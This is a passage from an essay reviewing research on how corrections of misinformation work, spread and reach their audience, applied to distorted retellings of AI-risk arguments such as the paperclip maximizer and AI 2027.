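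The two sides could still work together. Two weeks after the exchange appeared, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, another of the critics, joined van der Linden and colleagues in publishing *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A correction might even make people believe a false claim more strongly. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. One was President Bush's claim that tax cuts increase government revenue. According to a press report on a draft, which Nyhan posted on his website, about 35% of conservatives who read the claim alone believed it, compared with 67% of those who also read the refutation.

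Journalists and other researchers took this backfire effect to be how people generally respond to facts. ABC News told its audience that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to fit. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) argues that such accounts went well beyond the evidence. Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found the effect in two of five studies, and only among people already inclined to believe the claim. They had concluded that corrections "can sometimes increase" misperceptions.

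By then, other researchers had mostly failed to find the effect. One team tested corrections in numerous experiments, and none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined that team to test a correction of one of Donald Trump's claims about crime, which reduced false beliefs among both his supporters and his opponent's. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) reported another failed replication, on the flu vaccine.

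Nyhan's article clarifies that the 2010 results didn't show that all corrections are counterproductive. The cautious wording of the original conclusion supports this, although the abstract encouraged the stronger reading a little by saying that corrections "frequently fail" among the people most likely to hold the false belief. His view that backfire is "extremely rare in practice" is a revision, since it goes beyond what he could have known in 2010. He gives the later experiments as his reason for it, so readers don't have to guess whether he changed his mind or was misunderstood.

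Some psychologists proposed that corrections can also backfire because repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar and therefore easier to believe. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to reproduce a reported case of this involving vaccines and couldn't.

The risk should be greatest for people who hear the denial first. Connor Desai and Reimers had seen a hint of this in a later version of the warehouse experiment. Some readers had not read the earlier report and saw only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas was empty. They blamed the paint and gas as often as people who had read the report before the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the denial might have given them the idea, but Laurent and colleagues replied that the correction might instead have worked well for the other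 group.

Prike and colleagues tested the question directly in three experiments with 1,156 people. One of their stories was about a footballer whose team had dropped him for an important match. Some readers learned only that the reason was *not* a failed drug test. Both immediately afterward and a week later, they were no more likely to suspect drugs than people who had read nothing about a test. In the third experiment, which used stories chosen to make readers distrust the correction, the evidence was mixed.

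This is mostly reassuring for AISafety.info's editors, whose answer about conscious machines will reach some people who never thought AI risk was about consciousness. It is less reassuring for an AI company that denies its products are dangerous, because many readers will distrust the denial.

### What makes a correction last

Nyhan found that the effects of corrections can last for weeks but often disappear, especially when politicians or the media keep repeating the false claim. After President Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Few corrections are as clear as this one, and it reached far more people than a wiki page on the paperclip argument will.

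AI stories also get repeated. Readers who saw the AI 2027 authors' correction in January could have seen the claim about 2034 again in October. A single correction may not be enough if the altered claim keeps appearing, although how often people see the claim or its correction outside an experiment is a separate question.

Attempts to design more effective corrections have had modest results. The 2023 meta-analysis found that detailed corrections worked better than bare denials, but it compared different experiments, which may have varied in other ways too. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested blunt or hedged and simple or detailed corrections in replies to people who had said they would share a false story. With 2,228 participants, it found little evidence that bluntness or detail affected whether people accepted the correction. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded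 thinking accepted it more readily, whatever its style.

Explaining how an error arose doesn't seem to help either. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some readers that the false information was a deliberate lie and others that it was an honest mistake. Neither explanation worked detectably better than just calling the information false. Lena may be interested in how the factory owner was added to the paperclip story, but telling her probably won't make the correction more convincing.

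Some debunking guides recommend stating the fact before the myth, so that the myth is less prominent. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared the two orders in four experiments and found little difference. If anything, starting with the myth worked slightly better in one experiment after a delay. AISafety.info's editors therefore had no strong reason to avoid opening with the claim that AI risk is about evil or conscious machines. Leaving out the false claim might be worse. Connor Desai and Reimers cite earlier research in which corrections that explicitly repeated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it.

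The label may matter more than the order. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preprint, reports that corrections worked better when presented as fact-checks than when the same kind of correction was presented as a scientific disagreement. The AI 2027 authors' post reads like a fact-check of newspaper stories. Barnett and Yudkowsky's exchange is a disagreement, and the old texts don't support enough certainty to call Yudkowsky's note a fact-check.

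### Arguing with a chatbot

The experiments so far gave everyone the same correction, but a language model can answer each person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them about that evidence for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Belief hardly changed in a comparison group that chatted with the model about something else.

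The effect lasted, which is impressive because such effects usually fade. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. But the participants were volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, while many visitors to AISafety.info's chatbot left almost immediately.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the facts*, Costello and his colleagues varied the model's instructions. The conversations stopped working when the model had to persuade people without facts and evidence. In another 2025 study, Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results suggest that people responded to the content of the replies rather than the novelty of talking to an AI.

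The technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and other colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, which is encouraging, but someone has to give that instruction and know what counts as accurate. For a disputed text such as "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a chatbot could persuade people of either side's reading while quoting the essay correctly.

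### From facts to arguments

In all these experiments, the researchers know which claim is false and can make people read the correction. People correcting AI risk arguments seldom have either advantage. The experimenters made the warehouse closet empty when they wrote the story, but nobody can settle what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003 just by stating it.

The AI 2027 case is the most similar to the laboratory experiments. "Kokotajlo predicted that the world would end in April 2027" is a short factual claim that anyone can check against the scenario, so it is reasonable to guess that a correction would affect the people who read it about as much as the corrections in the experiments did. The claim that most LessWrong users believed in Roko's basilisk is also factual, but the evidence about it is incomplete, and readers who distrust LessWrong may distrust its correction. Prike and colleagues'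 third experiment gives some reason for caution there.

People can also accept a correction about who said something without changing their view of AI. A sceptic may accept that MIRI never predicted that AI would misunderstand us and still think MIRI is wrong about the danger. The sceptic may have other reasons for thinking so, so this isn't continued influence. Nyhan describes a similar pattern in politics, where people often accept a corrected fact but interpret it to suit their existing opinion, for instance by changing whom they blame. An experiment on AI risk would have to measure beliefs about what the source said separately from beliefs about the danger.

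Experimenters could adapt the warehouse method by giving people the factory version of the paperclip maximizer, showing half of them the wiki's historical note, and then asking everyone how the disaster could have been prevented. Someone who remembered the note but answered "word the order more carefully" would still be reasoning from the factory story. A third group would read only Yudkowsky's account, to measure how many people give that answer without having read the factory version.

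## The cost of refuting a claim and the speed at which errors spread

Outside the laboratory, someone has to find time to write a correction, and the error may spread widely before they finish. The common complaint that lies beat the truth combines the claim that refuting something takes more work than asserting it with the claim that falsehood spreads faster than truth.

Errors can spread quickly even when they are easy to refute. Anyone with a copy of AI 2027 can refute in one sentence the story that it predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but similar stories soon appeared in Croatian and Turkish. Other claims are hard to settle even with plenty of time. Barnett and Yudkowsky had years to discuss "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and they still disagree about what MIRI expected.

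### Brandolini's order of magnitude

In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini tweeted that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it", or about ten times as much. He had just read a book on the psychology of judgment and watched Silvio Berlusconi, a former prime minister, on a talk show. People now call his remark Brandolini's law, but he offered no measurements to support it. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed a long, dry dissertation to show what was missing.

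Some claims take even more work to refute, relative to the work of making them, than Brandolini suggested. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that he said had taken 15 minutes to make. If he worked eight hours a day, checking the video took 96 times as long as making it. But people remember such cases because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to the usual ratio.

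Nobody seems to have timed people making and refuting a representative set of claims. Researchers have instead mostly modelled how errors and corrections spread. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey, describes some models in which the truth starts to spread days after the falsehood and others in which official accounts release it as soon as they see the falsehood. *Agent Based Rumor Spreading in a scale-free network* (2018) simulates users who recognize a false story and alert whoever tried to convince them. Their correction spreads in much the same way as the story but never overtakes it. In a real Twitter hoax used for comparison, a correction appeared after about twenty minutes but was too weak to stop the story. These models leave out the work of writing a correction.

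*Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest waves of sharing on Facebook. Some required only a tap on a button, while the Ice Bucket Challenge required people to film themselves and nominate others. Things spread more slowly when passing them on took more effort. A correction that people must explain in their own words is therefore likely to spread more slowly than an error they can repeat with a tap.

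The imbalance may also depend less on whether someone is making a claim or refuting it than on how careful they are. Yates called experts and transcribed his interviews, and the man who made the video could have done the same. A careless refutation, such as "he never said that", takes a few seconds. Brandolini's remark therefore best describes cases where someone carefully refutes a claim that was made carelessly.

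The work needed to refute a claim also depends on its source, since a short post is much quicker to check than a figure that has passed through thousands of documents.

### What a reusable answer saves

Suppose a claim takes 5 minutes to write and its refutation takes 120, which is 24 times as long. If the author publishes the refutation as an FAQ answer, anyone who meets the claim again can find the link and post it in 2 minutes. After *n* uses,

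cost per use = 120/*n* + 2 minutes.

A refutation that is used only once takes 122 minutes. If it is used ten times, it takes an average of 14 minutes per use, and at 40 uses the average falls to 5 minutes, the same as writing the claim. A reference such as AISafety.info can use a refutation of a common misconception that often, but probably not a refutation of one columnist's misreading of Ruiz's essay.

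This calculation assumes that everyone who repeats the claim spends 5 minutes writing it again. If they can share it in 5 seconds, posting a link to the answer takes 24 times as long as sharing the claim, no matter how often people reuse the answer.

Reusing an answer doesn't save readers any time, because each new reader needs as long as the first. Suppose the claim takes 10 seconds to read and the answer takes 3 minutes. Forty readers would spend two hours on the answer and less than seven minutes on the claim. A shorter answer would help, but an editor who cuts too much may remove a condition and produce another altered version of the argument.

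### True and false rumors on Twitter

Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that falsehood flies and truth comes limping after it. The best-known evidence for something like this comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They collected rumors that six fact-checking organizations had investigated, then looked for replies on Twitter that linked to the fact-checkers' websites. They traced each reply to the original tweet and gathered its retweets. A tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it make up a *cascade*. The study covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people.

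False stories reached more people than true ones, which rarely reached more than 1,000. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False cascades also extended more steps from the original tweet and included more people at a single step.

People who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers, so popular accounts didn't explain the difference. After allowing for followers, account age and similar factors, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Removing automated accounts didn't change the main results.

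Fact-checkers might pick unusual rumors, so three students checked a separate sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had investigated. The results were nearly identical. However, the study compared separate true and false stories, whereas Swift was describing a falsehood and the correction that follows it.

A single rumor can also have many cascades, since many people may tweet the same story independently. True rumors were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found that true ones were shared more on average, though Vosoughi and colleagues considered it less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common. The claim that false cascades tend to grow larger is therefore better supported than the claim that falsehood always gets more total exposure.

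### What remains when the cascades are the same size

Cascades that reach more people are usually deeper and broader too, so these may not be separate advantages. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander tested this by selecting true and false cascades of equal size from the Twitter data. Juul's slides on the work, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, report no significant difference between the two groups.

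*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* reports that the same method did find differences between petitions, videos, pictures and news. This makes it less likely that the test was too weak to detect anything.

False stories still reached large sizes more often. A small advantage at each step can explain this. If each person who shares a story causes *R* others to share it on average, and *R* is below 1, then

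average cascade size = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

At *R* = 0.5, the average cascade includes 2 people. Raising *R* by 70%, to 0.85, increases the average to about 6.7. Real networks are more complicated, but a moderately more infectious story can produce much larger cascades without spreading in any special way.

Juul gives a similar explanation using a simple model of disease. For an outbreak to reach exactly four people, three more infections must follow the first, and all four people must recover. A more infectious disease makes large outbreaks more likely, but among outbreaks that reach exactly four people, infectiousness doesn't affect who is likely to have infected whom.

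In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Johan Ugander argued that platforms would slow true and false news alike if they restricted accounts with many followers or flagged stories that had passed through long chains of shares. He preferred making false stories less infectious, for example by asking people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it.

False rumors also last longer. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* gives an average lifetime of about 150 hours for false cascades and 72 for true ones. False cascades may last longer simply because they are larger, but their longer lifetime still gives people more time to correct them.

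The measurements of depth also need some caution. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who saw the story from whom. Their errors can grow as cascades get larger. Counting how many people retweeted a story doesn't require this inference.

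Other writers have changed the 2021 result in retelling it. Stanford Engineering's article introduced it as going against the conventional wisdom that fake news spreads faster and wider, although Juul's slides accept that it does and attribute the difference to cascade size. The article explains this correctly further down. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs*, in a discussion of false news, cites Juul and Ugander as showing that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. The 2021 study found this for petitions and videos, but not when it compared true news with false.

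### How late Community Notes arrive

Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), is closer to the race Swift described. Volunteers propose notes to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The form for writing a note, reproduced in *Request a Note* (2025), has options for misrepresentation and missing context as well as factual errors, so a volunteer could use it to correct an argument that changed in retelling.

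*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) tracked 237,677 posts that had received at least one proposed note. It compared posts whose notes became public with similar posts whose notes didn't, before and after the notes appeared. A public note reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. But the median delay before a note became public was 18.1 hours, and posts that got a public note typically received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about 6 hours. Only 10.1% of proposed notes became public.

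*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a late note can achieve. The researchers followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, including 6,757 to which X had attached a note. To estimate what would have happened to each of these without the note, they combined several posts without a public note into an average that had followed nearly the same course until the note appeared.

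Notes reduced reposts over the next 48 hours by 46.1%, but they reduced the total since the post's creation by only 11.6%. The difference shows how much of the spread had already happened, because

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come.

Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives about 25%, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts came before the note. The last column below shows the same calculation for notes that arrived at different times.

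| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Share still to come without a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | About 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | About 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | About 11% |
| 47 hours or more | 6.2% | 0.1% | About 2% |

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures do. For the same months of 2023, Chuai and colleagues estimated reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%, and their overall average is higher because the effect grew after those months. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024) also found that notes cut later sharing by almost half, but total retweets by only 16% to 21%.

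Notes had less effect on a post's views, which fell by 13.5% after a note and 5.5% overall. For the slowest quarter of notes, later views rose by 13.6%, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) mentions evidence that accounts can gain likes and followers after receiving a note.

X has since started reusing notes, according to Slaughter and colleagues. If a post includes an image or link from an earlier post that has a note, X can attach that note automatically. This works like an FAQ answer, except that nobody has to find the link, so it saves work and time. It wouldn't catch a post that retold the factory version of the paperclip maximizer in new words.

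People might also struggle to agree on a note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research in which contributors tended to criticize posts by political opponents and rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. If believers in AI risk and sceptics behave the same way, both groups could still agree on a note about April 2027, because they can check it against the scenario, but they probably couldn't agree on a note about what MIRI meant by "value specification".

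### Arguments that spread over years

Most of these posts had only a day or two to spread, and several of the press stories about AI 2027 appeared within days of each other. But AI risk arguments also spread through books, talks and articles, and people still discuss the paperclip maximizer more than twenty years after it first appeared.

Yudkowsky's earliest known correction of the factory story took fifteen years, far longer than the 18-hour delay, but a correction's value depends on how much of the spread is still to come. If people retold an argument equally often every year for twenty years, a correction after fifteen years would still come before a quarter of the retellings, about the same share as for the average note in Slaughter and colleagues' study. If the number of people who had heard it doubled every three years, half of those who had heard it by year eighteen would have heard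 it after the correction. Correcting an old AI argument may therefore still be worthwhile, especially if interest in AI keeps growing.

The disadvantage of slow spread is that people don't copy the argument exactly. A retweet reproduces the original post, so X can show the same note under every copy. Someone who explains the paperclip maximizer in a talk uses new words, with no correction attached. The disinfectant experiment showed how much can be lost in a few conversations.

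It isn't clear how many steps most readers are from the source. *Exploring the Complex Pattern of Information Spreading in Online Blog Communities* found that over 85% of the spread through social ties happened in cascades no more than three steps deep. *Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (2009) found that the largest cascades of citations tended to pass through several generations of papers. AI risk arguments spread through blogs and papers. If a popular blogger got an argument wrong, correcting that one post might help many readers. If an error had passed through generations of papers, readers could pick it up from many more places.

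We also can't assume that an AI argument spreads more easily once it has been altered in retelling. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumors were more novel than true ones, compared with what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. They didn't claim that novelty caused the retweets. A prediction that everyone will die in April 2027 is more surprising than a forecast about automated programming. But the factory story is no longer new, and people may repeat it because it's easy to explain.

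Researchers could test this by collecting posts about the paperclip maximizer and sorting them into the factory version and Yudkowsky's later account. They could compare how often people shared each version, adjusting for each author's follower count. The result might not apply to the basilisk, where the retelling changed who was said to believe the argument.

Simple wording may help corrections slow the spread of errors. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that a fifth-grader could read reduced later reposts by 47.4%, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade level. Notes also had less effect on posts that contained only text, as many posts about AI arguments do. These are correlations, so simplifying a difficult note might not produce the same gain. Still, they are another reason for AI 2027 to avoid abbreviations such as TED-AI.

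### Language models and the price of an answer

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that false news was already cheap to produce and that generative AI has made it cheaper. Language models can also write refutations, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. Whether AI helps people spread false claims more than it helps people refute them depends on which parts of the work it makes easier.

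Suppose the 120-minute refutation consists of 80 minutes of checking and 40 of writing. A model that cuts all writing time by 90% reduces the time for the claim from 5 minutes to half a minute, and for the refutation to 80 + 4 = 84 minutes. The refutation then takes 168 times as long as the claim, up from 24. If the model also cuts the checking to 8 minutes, the refutation takes 12 minutes and the ratio returns to 24. Faster writing alone therefore makes the imbalance worse, even though every refutation takes less time.

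Models can speed up much of the checking, for example by finding every mention of paperclips in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Someone still has to check that the model hasn't omitted a condition or taken a sentence out of context. In the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky, both sides had already found the relevant passages, so a faster search wouldn't have resolved much.

A chatbot could also save readers time, which a fixed-length FAQ answer can't do. Someone who already understands the paperclip maximizer except for where the goal comes from needs only a sentence or two, and a chatbot could give them that instead of the three-minute answer if they thought to ask.

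## Whether corrections reach the people who hold the drifted version

An accurate, convincing correction can still do almost nothing if few of the people who hold the drifted version see it. The share who see it is the correction's *reach*. Studies of news readers and academics suggest that reach is often very low, but it isn't clear that anyone has measured it for AI risk arguments.

### From 100,000 people to 1,400

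Suppose 100,000 people believe the factory version of the paperclip maximizer, and somebody has already written a good correction. If 5% of them see it, 40% of those change their minds and 70% of those stay changed, the number who give up the factory version for good is

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 1,400.

The writer could try to make the correction more persuasive, or try to show it to more people.

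| | See it | Change their minds | Stay changed | People corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original correction | 5% | 40% | 70% | 1,400 |
| More persuasive | 5% | 60% | 70% | 2,100 |
| Twice the reach | 10% | 40% | 70% | 2,800 |

Doubling any of the percentages would double the result, but only reach has much room to grow. Even if a correction permanently convinced everyone who saw it, 95,000 people would still believe the factory version.

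The calculation assumes that extra readers are as easy to persuade as the first ones. They may not be, because people who find a correction on their own are probably more interested in the subject. If the second 5% were half as likely to change their minds, doubling the reach would correct 2,100 people, the same number as better wording would.

It also treats the 100,000 as a fixed group. If 500 more people pick up the factory version every month, they will replace the 1,400 in less than three months.

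### The right fact-check for the wrong reader

The size of a correction's audience is a poor measure of how many people who believed the error it reached, since many of its readers may never have believed it. To measure that, researchers need to know which people read both the drifted version and the correction.

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) studied 2,525 Americans who let a polling company record their web browsing. In the last weeks of the campaign, 44.3% of them visited at least one untrustworthy news site, and 25.3% visited at least one of four national fact-checking sites. The two audiences overlapped more than the idea of "echo chambers" would suggest. About 42% of the people who visited an untrustworthy site also saw a fact-check, compared with 12% of everyone else, perhaps because the first group read more about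 politics in general.

But they rarely saw the fact-check they needed. The researchers identified 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker had challenged. Only three of them (2.7%) also read that fact-check. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 8%, and the browsing records would miss a correction seen on television or heard from a friend. Still, if 2.7% replaced the 5% in the calculation above, the correction would change about 760 minds instead of 1,400.

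These figures come from one election, and people's browsing habits can change. Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that older adults and conservatives, who were most likely to visit such sites in 2016, visited them less in 2020.

A more recent study, *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, examined the false claim that fraud is widespread in American elections. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues first confirmed in an experiment that a fact-check reduced belief in the claim, including among Donald Trump's supporters. They then used a language model to classify the articles that about 1,600 people had opened around the 2020 election. Joe Biden's supporters had seen an average of 14.3 articles challenging the claim, and Trump's supporters 3.5. Exposure was less common than even the lower average suggests, because fewer than half of Americans opened any article about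 election fraud.

Trump's supporters read about as much news as Biden's. They saw fewer challenges mainly because they used different outlets and read less about fraud, not because they skipped unwelcome articles in those outlets. The study left out social media, where the pattern may differ.

Someone who thinks AI risk is silly may be in much the same position. They can miss corrections without deliberately avoiding them, since they probably don't read LessWrong and have little reason to open an article about AI risk anywhere else. Even if the correction were published somewhere they already read, they would still have little reason to open it. The comparison has limits, though, because opinions about AI risk may not divide people by outlet as sharply as opinions about a presidential election do.

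### Rebuttals that other scholars don't cite

Corrections may not reach even academics, who should be easier to reach because they work with sources and can look up who has criticized a paper. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* describes a 2011 study by Jeannette Banobi and colleagues of seven well-known fisheries papers. Other papers had cited the originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. Citations of the originals didn't fall after the rebuttals appeared.

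According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, only 5% of the citations were critical of the original, and some authors cited a rebuttal as if it supported the paper it attacked. The blog also reported that researchers cited the originals "17 times more often" than the rebuttals. That figure compares the average original with the average rebuttal in a typical year, and there were more than three rebuttals for each original. The total citations give a ratio of about nine to one.

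Seven papers from one field are a small sample, but economists behave similarly. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) examined all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 criticizing or rechecking earlier papers. The comments received an average of seven citations a year, while the papers they discussed received 74. In three leading journals, including the *Review* itself, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers also mentioned the comment. The researchers saw no drop in citations of the originals, though they judged this from graphs rather than with a statistical test.

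Some of those comments made only minor criticisms, so ignoring them was harmless. But the result was similar when the researchers looked only at comments they thought people should cite. They also surveyed the authors on both sides, who often disagreed about whether the original paper's contribution had survived the criticism. So it is not unusual that Barnett and Yudkowsky's dispute ended without agreement on what the criticism achieved.

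The journal's former editors suggested why economists write few comments. Orley Ashenfelter thought comments count for less than other publications when universities decide whom to promote. Robert Moffitt mentioned the months of argument that follow a negative comment. Comments fell from more than 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2–3% in recent years, so many corrections may never be written.

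Larger studies have looked at replications, in which researchers repeat earlier work to check the result. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, took 204 economics papers that others had tried to replicate and compared them with papers that had similar citation histories. They found no sign that the 111 papers with negative replications lost citations. In psychology, von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

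*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) found a clearer decline. It estimates that 228 papers lost an average of 14% of their citations after a failed replication, and that the loss grew over time. Von Hippel studied fewer papers and could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the two results don't conflict much. If the decline is real, corrections do reach some scholars, but slowly, and most citations continue.

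### What citation counts can miss

A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's article pointed out that Plato and Kant have been rebutted hundreds of times, and nobody expects people to stop citing either one. Likewise, a correction of the factory story should change what people say about Bostrom's 2003 paper, not how often they cite it.

Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, examined how other papers cited a 2006 paper about the loss of ocean species. Its press release emphasized a projection that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. Critics published ten rebuttals, which had virtually no effect on how often others cited the paper. Branch read the relevant passages in 664 papers that cited it, and only 11% mentioned the 2048 projection. Far more discussed the main argument, about how species loss affects ecosystems.

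The projection appeared in 18% of papers in journals far from the subject, such as those on business or religion, but in only one of 55 papers that shared an author with the original. People writing in the distant journals probably knew less about the dispute, though this is an inference, since Branch didn't ask anyone what they knew. The pattern suggests that rebuttals can reach specialists without reducing citations, while people in other fields keep repeating the headline.

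The press was harder to reach. By 2010, the projection's lead author had worked with many of his critics on a new analysis, which predicted recovery in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes Banobi and colleagues complaining that a newspaper story that year, headlined "Fish stocks eaten to extinction by 2050", mentioned neither the rebuttals nor the author's revision.

### What AI researchers have heard

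Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people working or studying in AI how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. On his paperclip page, Yudkowsky uses it to explain why he expects a paperclip maximizer to want matter and energy. Of those surveyed, 63% said they had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and a third said the same of the AI alignment problem.

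Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. More than 37% must have heard of it, because everyone outside the 63% had, and so had some of the 63%. Anyone who relies on the abstract will therefore repeat a drifted version of Field's result.

The survey shows that many people in AI don't know the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they believe a drifted version. Some may know the idea under another name, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. People who claim to know a term well may also have learned it wrong. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety.

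People who knew more of the terms tended to be more worried. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is possible, but the relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

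Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the study would probably have missed a moderate effect. The readings argued for concern and did not correct anything the participants had misunderstood.

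Participants gave incompatible answers when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that we can turn AIs off if they misbehave. A correction of either belief would look like a new error to the participant who named the other.

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, as *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates said that most of them hadn't thought much about the more distant future or heard of AI alignment. If so, those researchers had no drifted version to correct and needed an accurate first explanation, which is easier to give than replacing a wrong one.

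When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. That is impressive for one conversation, but the effect was self-reported and could mean many things. The interviews also took a lot of time. If the 51% applies to all 97, Gates spent 1.3 to 2 hours talking for every person who reported a lasting effect, not counting the time spent finding them and arranging the interviews.

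### A poll about the orthogonality thesis

People who know the vocabulary can still disagree about what a term means. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. It implies that a brilliant AI devoted to making paperclips is possible, but not necessarily likely.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many effective altruists had turned the first claim into the second. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. On that reading, an AI's intelligence tells you almost nothing about its goals, and it would have a goal compatible with human survival only by luck.

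In the first poll, 14 of 16 people seemed to get the thesis wrong. The writer did not treat this as conclusive, because someone had pointed out that "no relationship" could mean that neither thing logically implies the other, which is close to the original claim. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though they may have been influenced by an earlier comment on the poll that called the stronger reading clearly false. The writer estimated that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis held the stronger version.

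The source's wording also contributed to the drift. "Orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, so the name suggests the stronger claim. Stuart Armstrong later argued in a paper that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The word "could" supports the weaker reading, but a quick reader might miss it.

The post names Rob Miles, the founder of AISafety.info, among the people who seemed to hold the stronger version. The evidence is a comment in which he asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals. He may have been making a separate argument about what is likely, not defining the thesis. But if people who write the standard restatements can hold a drifted version, someone can read the literature and still miss a correction.

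Neither Field, Gates nor the writer of the poll asked whether people had seen a correction. A survey could do this by asking people to explain the paperclip maximizer in their own words, then asking those who told the factory story whether they had come across Yudkowsky's later account. It would need to be large. If the true reach were 5%, estimating it to within one percentage point would take about

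1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800

people who held the factory version, more than sixteen times the number in Field's whole survey.

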